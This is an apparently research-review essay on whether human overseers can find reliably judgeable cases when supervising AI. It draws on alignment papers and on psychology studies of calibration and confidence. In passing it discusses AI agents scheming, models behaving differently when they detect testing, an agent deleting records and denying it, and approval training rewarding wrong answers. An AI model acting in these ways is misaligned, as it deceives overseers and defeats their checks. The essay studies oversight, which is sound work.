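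The mark also has to be quite precise if easy cases are rare. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a mark selects 80 of the 100 easy cases and 45 (5%) of the 900 hard ones. More than a third of the selected cases are then hard, and the overseers' accuracy on the selection is about 79% instead of 95%.

There are four main candidates:

- The overseer's confidence, as a stated percentage or a choice to answer instead of skipping.
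- Agreement among overseers who label the same case independently.
- A rule about the type of task, such as accepting labels on programs of under 50 lines but not on longer ones.
- The AI's own confidence in its answer.

The first two come from the overseers themselves, so a misleading item can defeat both: people are sure of the same wrong answer.

A rule about task type avoids this problem, but someone has to find a rule that works. Research on exams suggests this may be hard. Netík and Martinková (2026), in *Response-Free Item Difficulty Modelling for Multiple-Choice Items with Fine-Tuned Transformers*, write that experts' judgments of difficulty are not reliable enough to use alone. They also describe a competition to predict the difficulty of medical questions from their text, in which the best entries barely did better than predicting the average difficulty for every question.

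*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports similar trouble with a reading and writing test. When the researchers mapped the questions by meaning, easy and hard ones were mixed together, and GPT 5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were. But these studies concern fairly fine differences in difficulty within a single exam, so a rule might still separate broader categories, such as short programs from long ones.

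The evidence on AI confidence is less direct. Li and colleagues asked models to rate how difficult questions would be for students, then tested whether the ratings predicted the models' own mistakes. When comparing a question a model got wrong with one it got right, they found that the model had rated the missed question as harder about 56% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. GPT-5 reached 67%. But the models saw the correct answers when rating difficulty, and the researchers did not ask how confident they were in their own answers, so models might do better if asked directly. Even confidence scores that perfectly separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones would identify the cases the model can answer, which are often not the ones people can judge.

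## Tasks that may have no checkable easy cases

To refute the first premise, a critic has to find a task where people judge no cases reliably, or where the cases they do judge reliably all really belong to a different, easier task. The most detailed argument of this kind is about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, UK AISI, May 2026) places research tasks on two scales. One runs from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction from Leike. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as they do about whether a mathematical proof is valid. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, for example about what a research paper implies.

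The other scale measures how hard a task is to supervise. Recognizing a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, because few people could write down a rule for it, but easy to supervise, because almost anyone can tell whether a bus is there. Bowkis and colleagues put ordinary writing in the same group. They are concerned with *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which they define as fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

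This definition describes a task as a whole, but the historical evidence in the paper doesn't show people misjudging every case. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, until the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. The same physicists were right about much of optics, so their shared, confident error about the aether is an example of one misleading item in a field with plenty of easy cases.

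Physicists could correct the error because later experiments exposed it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this kind of correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, and that alignment researchers cannot safely rely on it at all. If they wrongly conclude that a powerful system is safe, they may discover the mistake only after deploying it.

### Measuring the right thing and adding up the evidence

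In the paper's scenario, people and AI agents together produce a safety assessment of the next, more capable agent. The assessment is an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming, where scheming means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues single out two judgments in this work as especially hard to supervise.

One such task may be judging whether a measurement captures what people care about. Developers cannot give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm just to see what it does, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of a model's internal activity. The score on an honesty test may be clear, but someone still has to judge how well it reflects honesty in general. Some of these judgments are easy. For example, an AI agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test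 that it is being tested. Any reviewer who notices the name can see the problem, but it is much harder to establish that a test has no problem of this kind.

The other judgment is how to combine evidence that is not independent. Suppose the odds of scheming start out even, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the agent is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall to 1 to 2¹⁰, a probability of about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, that this theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming agent produces the reassuring results as often as a safe one. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and another thousand papers based on the same theory would hardly change it.

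Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others may not show up in any comparison of two papers. A simple analogy is tossing two fair coins and recording three facts: how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third.

One commenter on the post accompanying the paper compares the problem to the pricing of complex loan products before 2008. Analysts had estimated the correlations from a period when house prices only rose, so each model looked right until prices fell. Another commenter expects less overconfidence than the paper does, because people will know that AI-generated research contains errors and will discount it. Millions of AI-written papers might then influence them only as much as thousands of human-written ones. Discounting every paper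 would make the final probability more cautious, but it would not produce an easy subset because it would not show people which papers were right.

### Why an easier substitute needs checking

Developers might try to avoid these judgments by training an agent on something easier. Bowkis and colleagues call the task that matters the *true task* and the substitute the *training proxy*. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that predicts those results well may have learned a lot about what drives models' behaviour, but if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the results it predicts are a poor guide to whether a model is honest.

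To find out whether skill at the proxy carries over to the true task, developers have to measure performance on the true task, which they could not do in the first place. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Researchers could understand generalization well enough to predict the outcome without measuring it, or they could find a better way to evaluate the true task.

The second option is less circular than it sounds, because developers need far fewer correct answers to check a proxy than to train on the true task directly. A few dozen cases are enough to tell an agent that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 60%. So even a very small easy subset would be useful, as long as its cases come from the true task and are typical of it.

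### Forecasts and experiments

Some tasks clearly have easy cases, because people can check their answers against later events. In 2022, 169 people forecast long-term dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, as well as nearer events. Some were subject experts and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 near-term questions that had answers by mid-2025.

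The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. The institute's post *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models later achieved on three tests. The experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and the superforecasters gave 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. If the three outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 740 chance of all three. If faster AI progress than they expected caused all three, the chance could be as high as 7%, and the forecasters made closer to one mistake than three. Resolved questions therefore provide fewer independent tests than there are questions.

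Someone who does well on tests of forecasts over about three years may be poor at judging risks over a century. For long-range forecasts, the easy cases available today are mostly obvious mistakes. If a forecaster gives human extinction a 5% chance by 2050 and a 3% chance by 2100, at least one figure is wrong, whatever happens. Overseers can reject such forecasts, but they cannot approve a forecast merely because it is consistent.

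Experiments have easy cases too, since other researchers can repeat them. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike suggests having AI models replicate their most interesting results many times. This would expose results that arose by chance, but not flaws that every repetition shares, such as a faulty dataset. It also wouldn't establish what the results imply about other systems.

Completed research projects may provide test cases that are closer to the judgments that matter. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving a model the notes, meeting records and code from a project that finished after the model's training cutoff, then measuring how well it continues the work. The researchers know how the project turned out, so they can check judgments that were hard to make at the time. But projects with a clear outcome may be easier to judge than those that never reached one.

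### Philosophical and moral questions

Philosophy looks like a stronger candidate for a task without easy cases, since few of its major debates have been settled. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study "conceptual questions" in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. These questions have no accessible correct answer and no accepted method for finding one, but people can make progress on them through argument. They hold that people can judge individual arguments more easily than conclusions. For example, it is hard to say whether utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most overall welfare, is the best moral theory. It is much easier to see that an objection about infinite welfare misses the point if the defender has limited the theory to finite cases.

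One item in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports what she believes. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4, a strong model at the time, gave it 0.9. A better critique is that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, that all her beliefs are true. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

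In this case people agreed almost perfectly, had clear reasons and outperformed a capable model. Other cases are less clear. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version with 1,461 arguments. It estimates that even the best possible judge would score only about 85 out of 100 against the human ratings, because those ratings are noisy.

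The index also includes parts of philosophy that have right answers. One part tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent, such as whether it ever rates "A and B" as more likely than A alone. Another has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, the study of rational choice. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. The index excludes 130 further questions about a model's attitudes to decision theory.

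Some individual philosophical arguments are easy to judge, but judging them one at a time does not settle a debate. Someone who rates every argument about utilitarianism correctly still has to weigh them against one another. Obvious moral cases also do little to show which moral theory is right. Hardly anyone doubts that it is wrong to torture a person for amusement, but nearly every moral theory implies that it is wrong. The theories give different answers in cases such as whether to kill one person to save five, but people disagree about those cases too.

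### Research taste

Research taste, the ability to recognize which projects are worth doing, is difficult to measure, partly because any convenient measure may capture something else. *TastyBench* uses how quickly a paper gathers citations, but describes this as a probably flawed substitute.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton instead asked ten experienced AI safety researchers to score 135 AI-generated research proposals, with four assigned to each proposal. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same prompt matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Agreement by chance would be about 50%.

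| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the researchers agreed no more often than chance. They agreed clearly more often than chance only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where they were strongly confident after discussion. When Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, agreement rose to 83%, but only 18 pairs of proposals were left, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 95%.

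One would expect this pattern if a task that looks like guesswork overall had a small easy subset. But people can agree and still be wrong, and nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which succeeded.

The recorded discussions help show which disagreements people could settle. About 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalize, and experiments might eventually settle some of those. In 21% of cases, the researchers gave different weight to qualities such as importance, novelty and tractability, and an experiment could not determine which weights to use.

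### Whole systems and rare failures

People can easily recognize some unsafe behaviour, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's records and then denying it. One such case may be enough to show that a system is unsafe, but no single case can show that it is safe, because safety depends on what the system would do in every situation it might meet.

In a comment on the post by Bowkis and colleagues, someone who works on testing physical AI systems recommends coverage-driven verification. Testers define the situations that matter, measure how many of them the tests have covered, and check whether the system behaved acceptably in each. They make many small judgments instead of one sweeping one, and can turn the failures they find into routine checks. The commenter concedes that the list of situations is never complete and that the method doesn't solve the hardest problem, which is systems that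 behave differently because someone is measuring them.

Aviation shows how a list can omit something important. Another commenter recalls that in the 1980s and 1990s, aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots worked as specified. Engineers could judge correctly whether the automation met its specification, but specialists in human behaviour had to point out that pilots could lose track of its mode.

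AI developers already use a similar approach called automated auditing, which Leike describes in *Alignment is not solved*. One model puts another in scenarios such as an imminent shutdown and tries to make it misbehave, while a third judges the result. Leike calls this the best available measure of alignment, though very imperfect. He adds that people can still read and understand what today's models produce, and that many current methods will no longer work the same way once people can't.

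Rare catastrophic failures are also difficult because ruling them out takes a very large number of trials. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of other uses. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million with 95% confidence, testers need about three million trials without a failure. At a rate of one in a million, a system used a billion times would still fail about a thousand times.

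Each trial may be easy to label, but nearly every label will be "no failure", leaving few examples of what the system should avoid. Developers can stage failures to get more examples, but these may differ from natural ones, as Leike warned about planted flaws. The trials also have to resemble real use, including its unusual circumstances, because even three million ordinary requests reveal little about a failure that occurs only in those circumstances.

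### The exchange between Leike and Pfau

An easy subset is of little use if people cannot separate it from the rest of the work. Leike and Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the UK AISI paper, disagreed about this in the comments under *Alignment is not solved*. Leike's team focused its scalable oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025, but made little progress and did not know why. Its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks it had labels for do not benefit from reasoning, so its techniques helped little on them. If so, the fuzzy tasks that people can label may not be representative of those that require long and careful argument.

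Leike did not think this had to delay the automation of alignment research. Researchers can already measure progress in several areas, including the weak-to-strong problem that Wen and colleagues gave to AI agents. For other areas, he suggested writing a detailed marking scheme and refining it until it was hard to cheat, training models on examples of good taste, or letting models try many ideas and keeping the best results. He said his team spends only a very small fraction of its research time on decisions based on taste.

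Pfau objected that fuzzy judgments occur throughout the work and cannot be isolated. A model that codes an experiment makes dozens of them, such as what to plot and which patterns deserve attention, and people cannot practically check them all. Human science can withstand such errors because different groups make different mistakes and criticize one another, but copies of one model, or closely related models, may all make the same mistake. Pfau also worried that these errors would become more common as models moved beyond work that people can judge well.

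Leike replied that most of these judgments arguably don't matter much. He expected a period in which AI does more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results. This would let people notice shared errors and adjust the models' instructions. For human-level research, developers could collect examples directly from alignment researchers. But he agreed that improving performance on fuzzy tasks was one of the biggest weak points of the plan.

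Pfau answered that models might also become too good in ways people cannot follow. A model that has produced many papers' worth of work in a week may develop sound instincts it cannot explain. People would then have to let the model direct the research by those instincts or give up much of the productivity.

Much of the disagreement depends on how many judgments matter. Suppose a project involves 200 small judgments, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a serious error. The chance of at least one serious error is 63% if all 200 matter, but about 5% if only ten do. Neither Leike nor Pfau offers a measurement of how many matter. Leike's reply also requires reviewers to recognize which results are important, and an earlier judgment about what to plot may have hidden the pattern they needed to recognize them.

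### Splitting a task until the parts are easy

People may be able to create easy cases by *decomposition*, splitting a hard judgment into parts, judging each part and combining the results. Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* describes a similar idea, "epistemic bootstrapping", in which people build on what they can verify to reach conclusions they could not check directly. They might verify a piece of work itself or the process that produced it.

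The best evidence for decomposition comes from mathematics. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* finds that results in mathematics favour this method when each step's answer can be verified on its own, but notes that open-ended work often lacks such answers.

When a fuzzy task is broken into parts, some of the parts may be fuzzy too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether a different, more capable model is scheming. Experts may disagree about this no matter how carefully it is separated from the rest of the assessment. They grant that decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but leave open how often that is true in alignment research.

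Dividing a hard task into easier parts may not let overseers judge it reliably if there are many parts. If a conclusion depends on 20 parts, and overseers judge each one correctly 95% of the time with independent errors, they will judge all 20 correctly only about 36% of the time. To get all 20 right 95% of the time, they would need to be about 99.7% accurate on each.

Overseers also have to combine the results. Debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whose conclusion follows if every step is correct, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that may share hidden assumptions. In the earlier example of ten papers, overseers could evaluate each paper correctly in isolation and still underestimate the probability of scheming by a factor of ninety. An AI agent could simplify this step by selecting a few key papers, but people would then have to trust its judgment about which papers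 matter most.

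## Whether people know which of their answers are right

Overseers may judge some cases in a hard task well, but they can keep to those cases only if they can identify them. The most obvious sign is their own confidence, which is easy to collect, and most people use it to decide whether to skip a question. It works as long as people tend to be more confident when they are right. Psychologists have tested this many times, and their results depend heavily on the questions they used.

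### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. A perfectly calibrated person is right on 60% of the answers they are 60% sure of, 90% of those they are 90% sure of, and so on. It takes many answers to show whether someone is calibrated. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the example of someone who assigns a 70% probability to each of 10,000 independent statements. If only 25 of them are true, something is wrong with that person's probabilities.

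*Discrimination*, which psychologists also call resolution, is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones. Researchers can measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This discrimination score is 1 if confidence separates the answers perfectly and 0.5 if it carries no information. A score below 0.5 means the person tends to be more confident when wrong.

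People can tell their right answers from their wrong ones without being well calibrated. Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, imagines someone who is right 60% of the time and who reports 90% confidence in every right answer and 89% in every wrong one. This person is badly overconfident, but their confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones.

Overseers who skip doubtful cases in effect set a confidence threshold and label only the cases above it. This depends on discrimination, which means being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose two overseers each judge 200 yes-or-no cases, and each is right on 120.

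| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 60% on all 200 cases | 99% on 50 cases, 80% on 150 |
| Share right at each level | 60% | 90% at "99%", 50% at "80%" |
| Calibration | Perfect | Overconfident at both levels |
| Discrimination score | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| Best selective accuracy | 60% | 90%, at 25% coverage |

Overseer A's confidence can't help a developer find easy cases, because any confidence threshold keeps all of A's answers or none. Overseer B is overconfident throughout, but a developer who keeps only the answers B is 99% sure of gets 50 labels that are right 90% of the time. By the formula used earlier, those 50 labels are worth 32 perfect ones, while all 200 labels from either overseer, weighted equally, are worth only eight.

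A common way to score confidence is to average the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe how the meteorologist Allan Murphy split this score into three parts:

Score = c(1 − c) + (1/N) Σ nₜ(rₜ − cₜ)² − (1/N) Σ nₜ(cₜ − c)²

Here c is the overall share of right answers and N is the number of answers. The sums run over groups of answers with the same stated confidence. Group t has nₜ answers with stated confidence rₜ, and a share cₜ of them are right. The first term reflects knowledge, the second is the penalty for poor calibration, and the third is the credit for discrimination.

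Overseer A's score is 0.24 + 0 − 0 = 0.24. Overseer B's score is 0.24 + 0.07 − 0.03 = 0.28, which is worse, although B's labels are more useful once the developer applies a threshold. The developer can also remove B's calibration penalty by reading "99%" as 90% and "80%" as 50%, which improves B's score to 0.21. The developer can't improve A's score in a similar way because A's confidence never varies.

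A developer who literally followed UK AISI's idea of giving less weight to less calibrated people would trust A more than B. It would be better to weight people by how well their confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones.

### Overconfidence and the hard–easy effect

In a typical experiment, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then state their confidence, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Lichtenstein and colleagues found overconfidence in most of the tasks they reviewed.

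Even certainty is a weak guarantee that an answer is right. In an experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, described by Plous (1993) in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, people were right on only 70% to 85% of the answers they were completely sure of. If errors were random, a label of that quality would be worth between 0.16 and 0.49 of a perfect one. One possible cause is that people look for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen and disregard evidence against it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested this explanation in *Reasons for Confidence* by having people list reasons for and against each answer.

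Overconfidence is usually greatest on hard questions and shrinks as questions get easier, until people become underconfident. Psychologists call this the *hard–easy effect*. Because the exaggeration varies with difficulty, developers can't correct for it the way they did with overseer B. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Stuart Oskamp in which 28 psychology students, 23 trainees and 21 experienced clinical psychologists read personality-test profiles of hospital patients and judged whether each patient had been admitted for psychiatric or purely medical reasons. All three groups were overconfident overall, but on the easy profiles they were right 87% of the time with an average confidence of 83%.

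Average calibration can hide the effect. In another experiment in the review, five people listened to words through noise, chose the word they thought they had heard and rated their confidence. They looked well calibrated overall, but were overconfident about words that were hard to make out and underconfident about clear ones.

The effect makes it risky to set a confidence threshold on one set of cases and use it on another. If "90% sure" means 90% right on ordinary programs and 65% right on unusually complicated ones, a threshold tuned on the ordinary programs will let in many wrong labels on the complicated ones. In an extreme case, a threshold may not help at all. In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people tasks that were practically impossible for them, such as judging from a chart whether a share price would rise or fall. People were right about half the time, but their average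 confidence was around two-thirds.

Training can improve calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which 14 people judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. After each session, they saw how their confidence compared with their accuracy. By the fifth session, the average gap between the two had shrunk by 48%, while it grew in a group of six who received no such feedback.

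But feedback may not help people tell which of their answers are right. Oskamp gave some of the students similar feedback, and their average confidence fell from 78% to 74% while their accuracy stayed at 68%. If people lower every estimate by four points, they become better calibrated, but the same answers still rank highest.

### Disputes about the evidence for overconfidence

Critics have argued that some of this overconfidence comes from the way researchers choose questions, because people who write a quiz tend to look for questions that will catch others out. Koriat summarizes experiments by Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), who compared informally chosen questions with questions drawn at random from a category, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. In the first experiment, people got 52.9% of the informal set right and were strongly overconfident. The overconfidence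 disappeared on the random set, where they got 71.7% right. Peter Juslin found the same pattern in 1994 when he compared questions that people had picked as good test questions with a random selection.

A second criticism is that random error in stated confidence can look like bias. Suppose an overseer has a 60% chance of being right on half the cases and an 80% chance on the other half, and states these chances with a random error of ten points up or down. The true chance is 80% whenever the overseer says "90%", which looks like overconfidence, and 60% whenever the overseer says "50%", which looks like underconfidence. Yet the overseer has no bias, because the stated chances average 70% and the overseer is right 70% of the time. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which extreme values of a noisy measure tend to overstate how extreme the underlying quantity is.

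Juslin, Winman and Olsson argued in 2000 that similar effects explain much of the hard–easy effect. Researchers often measure a question's difficulty by the share of people who get it right, and measure overconfidence by subtracting that share from average confidence. When chance lowers that share, the question therefore looks both harder and more prone to overconfidence.

Dorst (2020), in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, argues that even perfectly rational people will often look miscalibrated. For example, suppose an urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones, and someone will draw one coin and toss it 100 times. Before the draw, a rational person who knows the urn's contents is 60% confident that each toss will land heads. But either all of the tosses will land heads or none will, so this person is certain to look badly miscalibrated. Overseers could be in the same position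 if many of their judgments depended on one assumption about how a model works.

Dorst also describes how to construct a test that any rational person would fail. The tester starts with a large set of statements, each of which the person is 80% confident is true. If 80% of them are true, the tester removes those and keeps the rest. The person will be 80% confident in each remaining statement and always wrong. Training a model to win people's approval could have a similar but milder effect, because it rewards wrong answers that people accept.

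These criticisms weaken the claim that people are irrationally overconfident about everyday matters, but they are less reassuring about oversight. A confident wrong label has the same effect on a model's training whether it came from a bias or from a sensible reading of misleading evidence. Overseers also don't judge a random sample of everyday questions. Developers most need help where accuracy is close to chance, as it was on the informally chosen questions.

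### Low scorers and experts

Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported in 1999 that the people who did worst on tests of humour, grammar and logic overestimated themselves the most. The bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that recognizing a good answer takes much the same skills as producing one, so people who lack those skills cannot see their own mistakes.

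The Dunning–Kruger pattern can arise even if people don't differ in self-knowledge. If everyone guessed that they were at the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by about 52 percentile points and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 22. Regression to the mean adds to the gap between estimates and scores, because the lowest scorers include people who were unlucky on the day. Dorst argues that we should expect rational people to show both the hard–easy effect and versions of the Dunning–Kruger effect.

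Whether people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones matters more for choosing which cases to label than how they rank themselves overall. In an experiment reported in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) split 41 psychology students into two groups by their scores on a general-knowledge test. The lower-scoring group was right 52.8% of the time with 67.6% confidence, and the higher-scoring group was right 63.4% of the time with 71.9% confidence. The lower-scoring group was more overconfident, but on misleading questions both groups were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

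Expertise does not necessarily solve the problem either. In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Han and Dunning tested experts and non-experts on climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall, which could be explained by their getting more answers right, according to the John Templeton Foundation's account of the experiments. They were more confident than the non-experts in their right answers, but also at least as confident in their wrong ones. Resolution, the third term in Murphy's formula, was low for both groups. Replacing crowdworkers with experts would therefore give developers more correct labels, but it might not make the remaining errors easier to filter out.

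### Confidence follows consensus

Koriat's research began with a 1975 experiment in which people tried to match pairs of opposites in languages they did not know with their English translations, for example by deciding which of two foreign words meant "beautiful" and which meant "ugly". They were right 58.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. Their accuracy rose from 54% on their wildest guesses to 66% on the answers they felt most confident about, and it was unclear how they could sense which guesses were correct.

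Koriat repeated the experiment with many word pairs that most people would get wrong. On those pairs, people felt more sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. Their confidence tracked how appealing an answer was to people in general, and in the first experiment the appealing answer was usually right.

The 2008 experiment applied the same idea to 105 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers. Koriat sorted the questions into those that at least 28 of the 41 students answered correctly, those that at least 28 answered incorrectly, and the rest. The correlation in the table is gamma, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if people are more confident when they are right.

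| Type of question | Number | Average confidence | Share right | Correlation of confidence with being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear majority right | 35 | 80.6% | 77.8% | 0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | 65.0% | 52.6% | 0.04 |
| Clear majority wrong | 13 | 69.2% | 22.9% | −0.24 |

The questions in the last row are misleading items. Students were more confident about them than about the questions on which they were close to guessing, so an overseer who skipped the least certain cases would tend to drop the guesses first and keep the misleading items. The correlation across all questions was still positive (0.24), but only because questions with a clear majority for the right answer outnumbered misleading ones.

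Koriat (2018) found the same reversal in 16 experiments, five of them from other research groups. The tasks included comparing the lengths of lines, remembering words, predicting other people's preferences, and answering geography questions such as whether Toronto or Venice is farther north. (It is Venice.)

In a further experiment, Koriat gave 120 students 124 questions. Half were ordinary questions, which most people answered correctly, and half were misleading ones, which most people got wrong. The students were right on 68.6% of the ordinary questions and 31.0% of the misleading ones, but their average confidence was nearly the same on both, at 70.0% and 69.8%. Overall, they were right on 49.8% of the questions, with an average confidence of 69.9%. The discrimination score was 0.600 on the ordinary questions, 0.432 on the misleading ones and 0.516 overall. The overall score rose to 0.591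 when Koriat counted the majority answer as right even where it was wrong.

This closely resembles near-chance supervision. It shows that people can score near chance on a task overall yet do well on many of its items, while their confidence barely helps to identify those items. However, Koriat deliberately included as many misleading items as ordinary ones. On a set of questions drawn at random from natural categories, the discrimination score was 0.674. Most real tasks probably fall between these two sets, and nobody has established the proportion of misleading items in the work that AI systems will do.

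Koriat (2012) proposes in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* that people answer a question by recalling a small sample of considerations and choosing the answer that most of them support, and that their confidence reflects how consistently the considerations support the same answer. People with similar backgrounds draw on much the same considerations, so when one person feels certain of an answer, others will tend to choose it too. If most of the shared considerations are misleading, as when a city's fame suggests that it is the capital, people will agree on the wrong answer and feel sure of it.

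For example, suppose that four in five of the considerations people might think of favour the wrong answer, and that each person samples five of them independently. About 94% of people will then choose wrongly. About a third will find that all five favour the wrong answer, while only about one in 3,000 will find that all five favour the right one.

Response times in the 2008 experiment fit this account, since students answered faster when they chose the majority answer, even when it was wrong. An overseer's speed is therefore no better a sign of a correct label than their stated confidence. Koriat has since found that consensus also predicts people's judgments of whether they will later recognize an answer they can't recall, and of how well they have learned something.

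In the experiment by Baig and colleagues on research proposals, AI safety researchers agreed more often when they were strongly confident. If confidence follows consensus, this would happen whether their shared judgments were right or wrong. Agreement among overseers may therefore not be an independent check on their confidence.

Some people answer a misleading question correctly because they have direct knowledge. One of Koriat's participants knew that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and explained afterwards that he had lived there for most of his life. Confidence based on that kind of knowledge can be trustworthy even when nearly everyone else is confidently wrong, but the percentage a person gives for their confidence does not show what it is based on.

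### Whether a warning helps

Overseers might do better if they knew that some cases were misleading. Koriat (2017), in *Can People Identify "Deceptive" or "Misleading" Items*, tested this in five experiments by asking people to identify the items that most others would get wrong.

| Task | Information given | Misleading items flagged | Ordinary items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing lines and shapes | Some items are misleading | 53% | 51% |
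| Comparing lines and shapes | Exactly half are misleading | 51% | 49% |
| Geography questions | Some items are misleading | 46% | 47% |
| Geography questions | The correct answers as well | 64% | 35% |
| Trick problems and ordinary calculations | Some items are misleading | 45% | 20% |

In the first three experiments, people flagged misleading and ordinary items about equally often. On the geography questions with the clearest majorities, they flagged 36% of the misleading questions and 41% of the ordinary ones before seeing the correct answers. They could tell the two kinds apart only after seeing them. Koriat suggests that quiz writers can find misleading questions because they already know the answers. Overseers of a task that nobody can check do not have that advantage.

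In the experiments on lines and shapes, people judged whether each item was misleading, and they were about two percentage points less sure of that judgment when the item was misleading. This difference is too small to be much use for sorting individual cases, and it did not appear in the geography questions.

Trick problems were a partial exception. In a well-known one, which Kahneman and Klein (2009) discuss in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but a simple calculation shows that it costs 5. Koriat argues that people can sense something odd about such a problem because their first impression and careful reasoning lead to different answers. With most misleading geography questions, the way of thinking that usually gives the right answer gives the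 wrong one, so nothing seems odd.

Even for trick problems, flagging was a weak filter. If half the cases were tricks, and overseers flagged cases at these rates and skipped them, about 41% of the remaining cases would be tricks. Koriat also cautions that the comparison is only suggestive, because no clear definition separates the two types of problem by the process that leads to errors.

The warning may be more useful in tasks where overseers can slow down and calculate. A reviewer who knows that programs often fail on empty inputs can test for that directly, while a reviewer who is only told to watch out for deceptive cases has no new way to check and still relies on the same impressions as before.

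### Experience and feedback

Some professionals have far better intuitions than others. Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein studied the successes of people such as firefighters. When they set out to map their disagreements, they found that they agreed on most points. They argue that intuition becomes skilled only when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and people have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a broad consensus that expertise in decisions emerges only under specifiable conditions.

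Research in Klein's field found that nurses in newborn intensive care units could recognize dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how, but interviewers later identified the cues they used, some of which were missing from the medical literature. So an overseer who can't justify a judgment may still be right.

As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his unit's predictions were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is not a reliable sign of a valid intuition, because it often reflects how well the available information fits together, even when that information is poor. Koriat found something similar using a different approach.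 To judge whether an intuition is valid, Kahneman and Klein recommend looking instead at the environment and the person's history of learning in it.

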